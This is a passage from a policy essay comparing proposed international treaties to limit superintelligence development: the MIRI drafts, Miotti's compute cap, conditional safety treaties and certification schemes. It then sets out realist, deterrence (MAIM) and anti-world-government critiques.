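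Both governments would also use their own satellites and other intelligence to check compliance, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned, so neither would have to take an international official's word that its rival was complying.

The United States and China would be equals on the Council, but other countries, such as France and Brazil, would have much less say. The Council could amend the agreement for everyone without their votes, and a country that disliked the change could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join once they understand the danger, partly to keep their access to AI chips and if necessary under pressure from sanctions. They leave open which of these states might later get a seat on the Council. They suggest a separate arrangement for Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips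 are made, since it already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the NPT.

Whether a veto weakens a rule depends on what happens when the two members disagree. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Here the veto makes the rule stricter, because either country could stop the run by withholding approval.

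It has the opposite effect on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site and would need the agreement of the whole Council. If China suspected a hidden data centre in Nevada, the United States could prevent an inspection by voting no. Even if it voted yes, it would have a say in choosing the inspectors. China could still watch the building by satellite, and any American who reported it could claim asylum abroad under the draft's protections for whistleblowers, but these would be weak substitutes for going inside. Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections a critical function of the agreement, but the two states with the largest AI programmes could refuse them.

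### Violation and self-help

A party that suspected another of a violation could demand an explanation within five days. If the answer did not satisfy it, the Council could investigate. If the Council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend force. But it could not find the United States or China in violation without that country's vote.

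Five days is fast for diplomacy, but a large cluster could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling sooner. By the authors' figures, 10,000 H100s would take a little over a day and 100,000 would take under three hours. The authors think that intelligence agencies could find clusters of that size and that the ceiling is low enough to leave some margin before AI becomes dangerous. They are less sure that anyone would find 1,000 chips, which would take about twelve days to pass the ceiling.

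The draft deals with a deadlocked Council by letting states act alone. Any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" without a vote. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council would have to come first. Any action would have to be proportionate and end once the threat was gone, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review each action afterwards, but if the attacker had a seat there, it could veto any criticism.

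The legal basis for attacking a country outside the treaty is shaky. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers reject a right to strike before an attack is imminent, and training an AI model bears little resemblance to an armed attack. Because the Charter prevails over other treaties, the parties could not give themselves a wider right to bomb a country that had never joined.

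The precedents that the authors cite, such as the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, are also all against weaker states. Neither Iraq nor Iran could have destroyed the United States in return, as China could. The draft therefore adds little to the two Council members' existing means of coercing each other. It would give each of them earlier and better warning and leave the response to them, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed in 1946.

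### Leaving the agreement

A party could withdraw on the same grounds as under the NPT. It would have to give twelve months' notice instead of three and, before leaving, remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

These exit terms are much stricter than the NPT's, because a departing state would have to give up the machines it needed for a race. A great power that wanted to race would probably keep its chips anyway, and the other parties would then have to decide whether to use force. The paper acknowledges that North Korea left the NPT and carried on with its weapons programme despite sanctions.

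They also mention stronger devices that they left out of the text. Each government could hold a switch that permanently shut down the other's chips. Manufacturers could build chips that stopped working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Or the parties could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party left. The licences are the most interesting for binding a great power, because a chip would stop working when its licence lapsed, without a vote or a military strike. But they think it would take two to five years to develop good locks, which would have to withstand a state trying to break them. Each government would also have to accept that its rival could shut down computers its economy depended on, perhaps during an unrelated crisis.

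Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, that its numbers are guesses, and that many details would have to go into annexes. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. Scher and colleagues think the text would be technically sufficient if states adopted it soon, but that better algorithms or secret facilities could undermine it. They also warn that leaders might have to choose between the risk that a hidden project succeeds and the risk of abandoning the agreement to race themselves.

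The draft mostly controls the training of new models, which is easier to monitor than the use of existing ones. This approach relies on a judgment made in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Developers have released stronger models since, so negotiators would have to reconsider that judgment.

### An agency that could outvote a great power

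An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave the great powers no veto over inspections or findings. It is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The two versions have nearly the same limits on training and chips, so comparing them shows the effect of the voting rule.

The earlier draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency. All parties would meet at least once a year in a conference where each has one vote. An Executive Council would make most of the important decisions. Like the Security Council, it would have ten elected members and the same five permanent ones, but no member would have a veto, and most decisions would need only a simple majority.

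Eight votes would be enough to send inspectors to the suspected site in Nevada, even if all five permanent members objected. The five could not stop the Council by walking out either, since a quorum is two thirds of the members and the ten elected members could form one alone. The agency would employ its own inspectors and keep reports of lawful training runs confidential, whereas the later draft passes those reports to Washington and Beijing.

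This design comes closest of all to a decision rule that a great power cannot block, but it still has gaps. The inspected state would have to approve each member of the inspection team, so it could stall by objecting to names. Any party could block an amendment. The clauses on withdrawal and Protective Actions are almost the same as in the later draft, so a majority would have no more power than under that draft to make the United States admit inspectors. The draft begins with a disclaimer: "We are not policymakers and we are not well-versed in international law."

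The later version, the MIRI agreement, also moved away from the language of treaties. The earlier text, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, is labelled a treaty and states most duties with "shall", the usual word for a legal obligation. The MIRI agreement states many of the same duties in the present tense ("Each Party ensures") and has no article on signature or ratification. A document can be a treaty under any name if states intend it to bind them in international law, but governments would have to settle whether they intend this before anyone could rely on the agreement.

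### Two shorter treaties

Miotti (2023) proposed the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. His ban is broader in one respect, because it covers possessing and using AI systems above the ceiling as well as developing them. Companies would therefore have to withdraw many models already on the market. Developers working between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they were following safety regulations.

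The prohibition is strict, but the treaty provides very few means of verifying or enforcing it. Each state would enforce the ban at home, declare its own large concentrations of chips and report suspected violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. The parties would promise only to negotiate in good faith to create an enforcement agency and to admit independent evaluators. The Marshall Islands sued over a similar promise about nuclear disarmament, without success. The parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and any party could leave on six months' notice.

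Miotti proposes that the treaty take effect sixty days after a second country ratifies it, so it could start with only the United States and China, which would cover most of the problem, or with two countries that have no advanced AI.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require less at the start. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that developers could keep building models above a compute threshold unless evaluators found an unacceptable risk, in which case the state would have to pause the work. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and provide the evaluators. Accredited private auditors would check the developers' security and management. The treaty would cover civilian and military models, and the paper says that the United States and China would both have to join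 for it to work.

This would be easier to sign than a ban, because a government would give up nothing until somebody found a danger. The difficulty is deciding who makes that finding. According to the paper's review of earlier work, institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country. American officials would then judge American models, and Beijing would have to trust the result. When the paper was written, China did not yet have an official national institute, though five Chinese bodies together did similar work.

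Evaluations also cannot currently certify a system as safe, according to the British institute. So an official who wanted to stop a national champion would face strong pressure at home without conclusive evidence, and other countries could not vote to overrule a decision to carry on. Scholefield and colleagues think international inspectors "may" be useful, but they leave enforcement to each state and propose no penalty, voting rule or exit clause. They also accept that governments might need to see real harm from AI before agreeing to a treaty.

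The proposals in their review would start regulating AI at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, so even supporters are far from agreeing on a common limit.

### Frameworks and certificates

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, proposes a more gradual plan. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it in 2024. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, states would begin with a general convention and then add detailed obligations in separate protocols. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine possible protocols, on sharing the benefits of AI, dealing with its risks and making decisions about it. Only a joint international laboratory could develop AI whose risk exceeded a "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop AI above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate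 controls existed.

This approach is attractive because governments can make firm commitments where they agree and looser ones where they do not. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, two legal scholars who also favour a framework convention, warn that such a convention could be too broad. They recommend listing the protocols at the outset, with timelines for negotiating them, and deciding early how to verify compliance.

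The weakness of using protocols to restrain a great power is that each one binds only the states that accept it. The United States ratified the UN climate convention in 1992 but never ratified its Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions. A country could likewise play a leading role in an AI convention and stay out of the one protocol that would restrain it.

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), proposes a system similar to the one for civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines and leaves the inspection of airlines to those governments. The proposed International AI Organisation would set standards and certify countries whose own regulators enforced them. According to Scholefield and colleagues, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified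 countries to keep its own certificate.

This is a form of outcasting, which enforces a rule by denying violators the benefits of cooperation instead of using force. The restrictions would follow from the loss of the certificate, so no council would have to vote for sanctions. If the United States and China were both certified, most other countries would have a strong reason to comply. The threat would be weaker against the United States, because its customers would have to give up American AI to carry it out. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep its most dangerous project in a military laboratory.

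The table compares the six designs.

| Draft | Who must join | Who decides | Who can block | What inspectors check | If the United States or China breaks the rule | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China first, then as many others as possible | A council of those two, by consensus | Either of the two | Chip clusters, chip factories, training runs, researchers | The council cannot act against it without its vote; other parties may use sanctions, sabotage or force | Twelve months' notice; gives up large chip clusters; may still face force |
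| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Major governments; the permanent members have reserved seats | A council of fifteen, mostly by simple majority | No single state, except on amendments | Chip clusters, chip factories, training runs, researchers | The council can order inspections and call for sanctions; parties may use force | Twelve months' notice; gives up large chip clusters; may still face force |
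| Scholefield and colleagues | The United States and China | National AI safety institutes | In practice, the state whose institute runs the tests | Models, developers, cloud providers, chip supply | Its own government has to pause the work; no penalty | Not specified |
| Miotti | Any two states | Yearly conferences, later an agency | Permanent members, in the Security Council | Chips that states declare; wider access after further talks | Negotiation and a report to the Security Council | Six months' notice |
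| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | States that choose to, protocol by protocol | Left to negotiation | Any state, by staying out of a protocol | Left to the protocols | Left to the protocols | Left to negotiation |
| Trager and colleagues | Enough large markets to make exclusion costly | The new organisation certifies; states control trade | Each state, over its own trade | How well national regulators enforce the standards | It loses its certificate and its trade in AI products with certified states | Gives up its certificate and that trade |

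None of the six proposals meets all four requirements for binding a great power. Both MIRI drafts provide for thorough inspection of declared sites and make leaving costly, but only the earlier one has a vote that a great power cannot block. Apart from a war that could ruin both sides, neither has a penalty that such a power would clearly have to take seriously. Trager and colleagues propose the most usable penalty, but their organisation would inspect regulators and have no authority over military work. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty could bring outsiders into American and Chinese laboratories if the parties agreed to international inspectors, but it meets none of the other requirements. Miotti's treaty imposes a clear duty but is easy to leave. The CIGI convention could in principle meet all four requirements through its protocols, if the great powers signed them.

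### What the veto buys and what it costs

The argument for a veto is that the United States and China would not join a treaty without one, and a treaty that excluded them would not address the main danger. A government can defend a treaty at home more easily if no foreign majority can order inspectors into its laboratories, but the veto also protects that government if it cheats.

Supporters can reply that the veto weakens such a body less than it seems to. If eight members of a council voted to inspect a site in Nevada, American guards could still refuse to open the gate. Walter Lippmann and others said much the same about the Baruch Plan. This is a good argument about force, but a lawful finding against the United States, which a veto would let it suppress, could justify sanctions and sway some of the people doing the work.

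A more serious problem arises when the two powers agree with each other. Under the MIRI agreement, they could jointly raise the ceiling on training, approve exemptions above it or decide not to inspect each other, and no other party would have a vote. A body that depends on the consent of two governments can help each restrain the other, but it cannot restrain them when they act together. If Washington and Beijing both came to believe they could handle superintelligence, the rest of the world could legally object only by leaving the agreement.

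Negotiators have some room between a veto and majority rule, and the most important choice is whether inspections go ahead by default. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and the inspected state has no vote. The United States and China both ratified the convention on these terms. The precedent is modest, because no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, but it suggests that a great power will sometimes give up its right to block an inspection.

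Another way to make joining easier is to start small. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path that begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, followed by secure communication channels, then advance notice of large training runs and trials of verification, and finally the full agreement. But they also warn against delay, because they expect inspection to become harder as chips spread and governments see more reason to build secret facilities. The years spent building trust could therefore make the final treaty less reliable.

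### Several institutions instead of one

Some researchers doubt that any of these treaties is achievable soon, including Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Scholefield and colleagues summarise the obstacles raised in this literature: great-power rivalry, the different approaches of the United States, China and the European Union, and the long time it takes to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

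Klein and Patrick would build on the existing "regime complex", a loose set of overlapping institutions that different states join for different purposes. For AI, it already includes the UN, the G7, the BRICS group of large emerging economies, technical standards bodies, the safety institutes and the international summits on AI. In the short term, they expect it to produce non-binding agreements, declarations and shared norms, which might lead to treaties later. Their model is climate policy, where treaties, scientific panels, UN agencies and small groups of countries work in parallel.

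A loose network of institutions suits problems where partial progress is worth having. If one body fails to agree on a standard for labelling AI-generated images, another may succeed, and the delay does little harm. The network suits existential risks less well, because a great power can choose the forum with the weakest rules, and one gap may be enough for catastrophe. But Klein and Patrick's claim is about feasibility, and a loose network's failure to bind great powers does not show that a binding treaty is achievable.

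The network could still do work that a treaty would need. Scholefield and colleagues favour a treaty, but they would start with measures that countries can take now, such as security audits of AI developers, incident reporting and rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. These measures would not persuade a government to halt its most advanced work while its rival carried on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A president who believed that estimate would want to inspect Chinese data centres before agreeing to stop.

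## The case that no international body can bind a great power

Even a president who had inspected every Chinese data centre might abandon the agreement as soon as staying in it looked dangerous. This is what realists would expect, since their school of international relations explains what states do mainly by their power and their fear of one another. On this view, a treaty can record what the great powers already want, but it can't make one of them do something it believes would threaten its survival.

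### Why realists expect treaties to fail

John Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, derives this conclusion from five assumptions:

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every state has some military means of hurting others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions, which may also change.
4. States want above all to survive.
5. They think strategically about how to survive, although they sometimes miscalculate.

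These assumptions can hold even if no state is aggressive. A state that others might attack, and that has nobody to call for help, still has to protect itself. The surest protection is to be stronger than everyone else, so even states that only want to be safe end up competing for power. Some realists disagree with Mearsheimer and think states mainly try to preserve the existing balance of power, which leaves more room for agreed limits.

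Mearsheimer gives two reasons why cooperation is difficult in such a world. States care about relative gains, or how well they do compared with a rival. A cap on AI training might make both the United States and China safer, but China could still reject it if the cap left the Americans with more chips. States also fear cheating, above all in military matters, where a new weapon can shift the balance quickly and give the cheater a chance to win outright.

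Mearsheimer describes institutions as sets of rules that states negotiate and must then choose to obey. He argues that the strongest states write these rules to keep or enlarge their share of power. His main example is NATO, which he calls an American tool for managing the Soviet threat. He wrote that with the threat gone, NATO would have to disappear or reconstitute itself. It has since grown from 16 members to 32, and realists and their critics can disagree about whether it reconstituted itself or simply survived.

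The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner made a similar argument about law in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They argue that states comply with international law for four reasons: they already want to do what the rule requires, they need a common standard and don't much mind which one, they expect the other side to retaliate later if they cheat, or a stronger state coerces them. The law itself does not make a state act against its interests in any of these cases. An AI treaty between great powers would rely mostly on the fear of later retaliation, and a government that expected to win the AI race permanently would have little reason to fear it.

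Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, asked why governments invest so much in institutions if these matter so little. Mearsheimer had suggested that American policymakers were hostile to realism for ideological reasons, which Keohane and Martin found hard to reconcile with realism's dominant role in policy debates. John Ruggie (1995) added that the Americans who built the post-war order had institutional aims in the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and that realists opposed them throughout. These replies make it hard to believe that institutions do nothing. They are weaker evidence that institutions bind the states that design them, because the United States might value an institution for restraining other countries.

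Mearsheimer still sees great-power competition as endemic in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), which covers the past 226 years. According to a summary in India's World, he counts nine great-power wars in the earlier era, when there were several great powers, while the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. He thinks the number of great powers is important to this difference. But the two superpowers also had nuclear weapons and, later, arms control treaties, so it is hard to separate these causes using the historical record.

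He does accept that rivals make deals, including Cold War arms control agreements, when the terms roughly match the balance of power and ease the fear of cheating. Under realism, a limited treaty between the United States and China is therefore possible, but it would last only as long as the conditions that produced it.

### Promises made before power shifts

The commitment problem explains why those conditions matter so much. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that states know their own strength and resolve better than their rivals do, and may gain by bluffing. The other is the commitment problem, in which a state may be unable to make a believable promise to keep the settlement.

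Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Fighting is therefore worth 40 to each, so both would prefer an even split. Now suppose that one state will have a new weapon next year and a 95 per cent chance of winning. It can promise today to keep to the even split. But next year a war would be worth 85 to it and less than nothing to its rival, so it could demand almost everything. The rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight now, even if nobody is lying and both sides agree on the odds.

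Robert Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in three situations: preventive wars, surprise attacks by states that gain from striking first, and bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power. His example of the last is Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. A treaty on AI chips would raise the same problem, because a government that gave up its chips would be less able to resist the next demand.

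Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the problem to an American lead in AI. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting power to get its way in every field. Good behaviour now proves little about how a country will act once other states can no longer restrain it. The US government's aims may also change as domination comes within reach, or after an election.

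A state can try to make a promise believable by attaching a cost to it, and Patell and Guest examine four ways to do so:

- It can make a public pledge and suffer in reputation if it breaks it. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might have no means to punish a dominant power.
- It can spend resources immediately, whatever it does later. An aggressive government would gladly spend them too, since it needs to avoid an attack until it is ready.
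- It can accept a stream of future costs, which has the same flaw.
- It can put up something it will recover only if it keeps its word, such as assets in escrow. This changes its incentives directly, but the deposit would have to be worth more than world domination.

A treaty is mostly a pledge of the first kind. An international body could hold the deposit for the last kind, although a dominant power might seize it back.

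The United States could also try to make domination technically impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. But developers don't yet know how to make a system refuse reliably. Even then, foreign governments would need to know that no secret systems existed, and that the approved ones would not help build successors that lacked this restriction.

All this assumes that a rival is certain of what is coming. Patell and Guest think a real government would have doubts. It might not believe that AI could overcome nuclear retaliation, that the United States would get such AI first, or that Washington would use it for conquest. It might also expect to catch up. Partial reassurance could then be enough to prevent an attack.

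Supporters of a treaty also reply that if a limit on training stops any state from pulling far ahead, nobody needs to believe promises about what that state would do with a decisive advantage. This works only if the agreement also stops secret work on better algorithms, which inspectors would find hardest to check.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If promises are unreliable, a state can threaten to wreck a dangerous project before its rival finishes it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, contains the main version of this idea. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They think that militaries want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, that a treaty without verification would be "toothless",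 and that states would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their alternative mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. The threatened state would therefore spy on the project and, if necessary, sabotage it. It could start by secretly corrupting training data or making chips fail, then move to open cyberattacks on cooling and power, and finally to missiles. Because each state would expect this, none would try to get far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position, and that states need only recognise it.

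Deterrence of this kind depends on three assumptions. The first is that rivals can find the project and reach it in time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an unpatched flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies, and that nobody can defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The assumption would weaken if developers learned to build dangerous systems with less computing power, spread over many sites.

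The second assumption is that states know which projects are dangerous enough to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a bid for a monopoly on power, and about fully autonomous AI research in which thousands of AI systems design their successors. Neither has an obvious starting date. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to do research. Sabotage would follow a forecast that might be wrong, unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an explosion that everyone can see.

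Finally, the victim has to accept the damage without escalating. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree on what each step means, prefer cyberattacks to missiles and build data centres far from cities. These measures would help, but a government could still mistake an attack on a power plant for the beginning of a war. The commitment problem also reappears, because a state that expects to lose its ability to sabotage a rival has a reason to attack early.

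Hendrycks and colleagues want to supplement sabotage with formal understandings against fortifying data centres, modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. They also favour joint off-switches and inspections to show which data centres merely serve consumers. They say the stand-off should not last for decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that monitoring, combined with limits on AI infrastructure, could make a regime of threatened sabotage more stable. With those additions, the scheme resembles the MIRI agreement, which also lets states attack a forbidden project without a vote. The main difference is whether the two powers write the limits down and run a common inspectorate.

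*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how much monitoring an agreement would need. In its starting case, a secret breakout by the country that is behind takes twelve months. To make cheating not worthwhile, monitors would need to catch violations at an average rate of about one every 31 months. At that rate, an attempted breakout would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time. By the same formula, cutting this to 5 per cent would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, and a three-month breakout would quadruple that requirement. Faster progress could therefore make an effective agreement unacceptable, because neither country will accept monitoring whose burden outweighs its gains from cooperating.

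### Keeping a lead

Others would rather win the AI race than prevent it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds the best people in every mental skill. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake.

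In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing before arguing against it. Supporters of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who that is, and that some other country is racing or will race. They add that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so slowing down would also slow safety research. In an illustrative table, two countries each get 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

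Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is dangerous for the winner too. A hurried developer has less time for safety work and is more likely to lose control of its system, and fear of its victory could provoke a preventive war. Suppose these dangers take 1.5 points from each country whenever either one races. Racing alone then yields 2.5 points and mutual restraint still yields 3, so a country does best to hold back if its rival does, but to race if its rival is certain to race. The numbers are illustrative, but if the dangers are that large, each country mainly needs assurance that the other is holding back, which inspections can partly provide.

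They also doubt that AGI would bring complete domination, or that a race is already certain. One country's decision to race makes it more likely that others will.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the race for a reason that realists should find persuasive. A huge American project in the desert would be visible from space, and China would not wait quietly for the result. A government can threaten to sabotage others while racing itself, but it can't count on both strategies succeeding, because MAIM works only if nobody can build a decisive lead.

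Direct bargains fit realism better. Two rivals can trade limits of similar value, check compliance with their own satellites and leave when the deal no longer serves them. The ABM Treaty restrained American missile defences for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The United States also finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023. Great powers have thus kept promises that required them to give something up, though a realist can answer that they had limited use for these weapons, or left once the balance of power had changed.

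### The American government's objections

The United States government goes further than the realist claim that international control of AI can't work. It objects to such control on several grounds. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' efforts to take centralised control of AI. The day before, Trump had asked the General Assembly to end the development of biological and nuclear weapons. He suggested that an AI-powered verification system could offer some protection, The Signal reported in *Trump warns against globalist agendas in UN address, holds bilaterals* (2025). So the administration could support international verification of weapons.

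In his General Assembly speech of 22 September 2026, Trump said the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. He said he would not stifle a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and that his government would watch AI through the Department of Justice. Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) reports that he also rejected global government and promised to oppose global taxes. He likened those who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change, according to *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion column in The Indian Express.

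These objections concern sovereignty, growth and American leadership, along with a belief that critics exaggerate the danger. The sovereignty objection applies mainly to bodies that could outvote the United States. A state exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1923. Binding limits would slow growth, and whether that is justified depends on how large the risk is. Oversight by the Department of Justice might be enough for American companies, but it would not apply to a Chinese laboratory.

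Chatham House, a British think tank, sees little incentive for Washington to limit its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home. But it thinks a crisis could change that by making inaction clearly worse than coordination. Trump's speech is good evidence of current policy but weaker evidence of what a later president would accept after a disaster. His diplomacy also leaves room for deals. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis of his 2025 speech described his diplomacy as transactional and preferably bilateral.

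Trump's hostility to international bodies is hard to explain under strict realism, because a president would have little reason to oppose them so firmly if they had almost no effect on great powers. *Trump lays out his agenda as middle powers call for more cooperation* (Kelemen, 2026) reports that he even urged other countries to leave the International Criminal Court. He may fear that judges, allies and his own officials would take a ruling seriously, which would give an institution some influence even without an army.

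### Evidence against each side

A realist can explain any act of compliance by saying that the state must have wanted to comply. Testing the theory requires a case where a great power thought a rule was against its interests and could have broken it safely. It would count heavily against realism if the United States kept to a limit on AI after gaining a clear lead, or if China admitted inspectors to a military site after voting against the inspection. A treaty that lasted only while the two countries were equally strong would be much weaker evidence.

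Supporters of a treaty would have to revise their view if the American and Chinese governments both believed that superintelligence would probably kill their own people, had a reliable way to check each other and still refused to sign. They would also have to revise it if a well-monitored agreement collapsed as soon as one side saw a chance to get ahead. On 21 September 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for international oversight of AI, and The Indian Express notes that neither the United States nor China signed. This doesn't settle the question, because realists would expect it and so would anyone who thinks that leaders are not yet convinced of the danger.

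MAIM would fail if a state openly automated its AI research and no rival tried to stop it, or if an act of sabotage led to a wider war. AI systems already contribute to the design of their successors, and no great power has openly attacked an American AI project in response. Perhaps no project has yet gone far enough to provoke an attack, or rivals are sabotaging projects in secret, or they are less willing to act than Hendrycks and colleagues believe. The strongest evidence against the national-lead strategy would be a rival that kept catching up within months, because the leader would then have taken the risks of a race without gaining time to use its advantage.

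## The case that a body this strong would itself be a danger

Realists doubt that any international body could overpower the United States or China, but other critics worry about what would happen if one could. A body able to shut down an American data centre against the president's wishes could also do many other things, and perhaps no state could stop it. It might become a tyranny or impose a mistaken rule that nobody could correct. The great powers might also capture it and use it to bind everyone else. A safeguard against one of these dangers may do little about the others. For example, a court could protect people from an abusive inspectorate and still have to apply rules that Washington and Beijing had written to suit themselves.

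### Tyranny with no outside

Immanuel Kant held in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that separate states tend towards war unless a federation prevents it, but he still preferred them to a single power that absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He wanted peace to come from a balance between vigorously competing powers.

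Kant insisted on international institutions as a means to peace, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* notes. Pauline Kleingeld (2004), in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, discusses the danger of despotism in a "state of states" established by coercion. Kant proposed a league that states would join freely and that could not coerce them, so it would be little use against a great power that broke its word.

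In Kant's day, orders travelled by horse and ship. A modern government can monitor a building on another continent almost as easily as one nearby, so a world state might hold together better than he expected. This would make the collapse into anarchy that he predicted less likely, but a despotism could also last longer.

Bryan Caplan, an American economist, examines how long a totalitarian government could last in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The worst regimes of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived, and he asks whether this was luck. Nazi Germany fell only because other countries defeated it. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were very secure even while millions starved. Both systems softened when new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth. Caplan thinks this happened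 mainly because senior officials could see that other countries were freer and richer.

A regime can cut its officials off from such comparisons, as North Korea does, but it then falls behind in technology and military strength until its neighbours can remove it. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. It could stagnate safely because there would be no rival armies and no richer countries for its officials to compare it with. Caplan calls the non-totalitarian world a "safety valve". He thinks better surveillance would do little to prolong such a regime, but that brain scans exposing sceptics inside the ruling party would do more, as would medicine that kept the leader alive.

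Ilya Somin, an American law professor, argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that a world government would take away people's ability to escape a bad government by moving abroad.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate rises to 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 per cent if the number does not fall. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most a one-in-five chance, since a higher chance would push the total above 5 per cent. He admits that the figures involve guesswork, and they are useful mainly for showing how much of the danger he attributes to political unification.

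Caplan's argument concerns a complete political union. It applies more directly to Clark and Sohn's plan, under which every country would disarm, than to an agency that inspects data centres, whose members would keep their own police, courts and armies. But Caplan also describes how a narrow body could grow. An environmental agency with enough power to achieve its goals would, he says, end up running much of its members' economic policy, because so much of the economy affects the environment. An agency that controlled advanced chips might expand in the same way.

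### One rule for the whole world

A world authority could do great harm even if its officials were honest. When countries follow different policies, people can compare the results, which Caplan lists among the main benefits of having many governments. In the late 1950s, West Germany and many other countries allowed the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The American drug regulator had doubts about its safety and withheld approval. If a single world regulator had made West Germany's decision, American families would have been exposed to the drug too.

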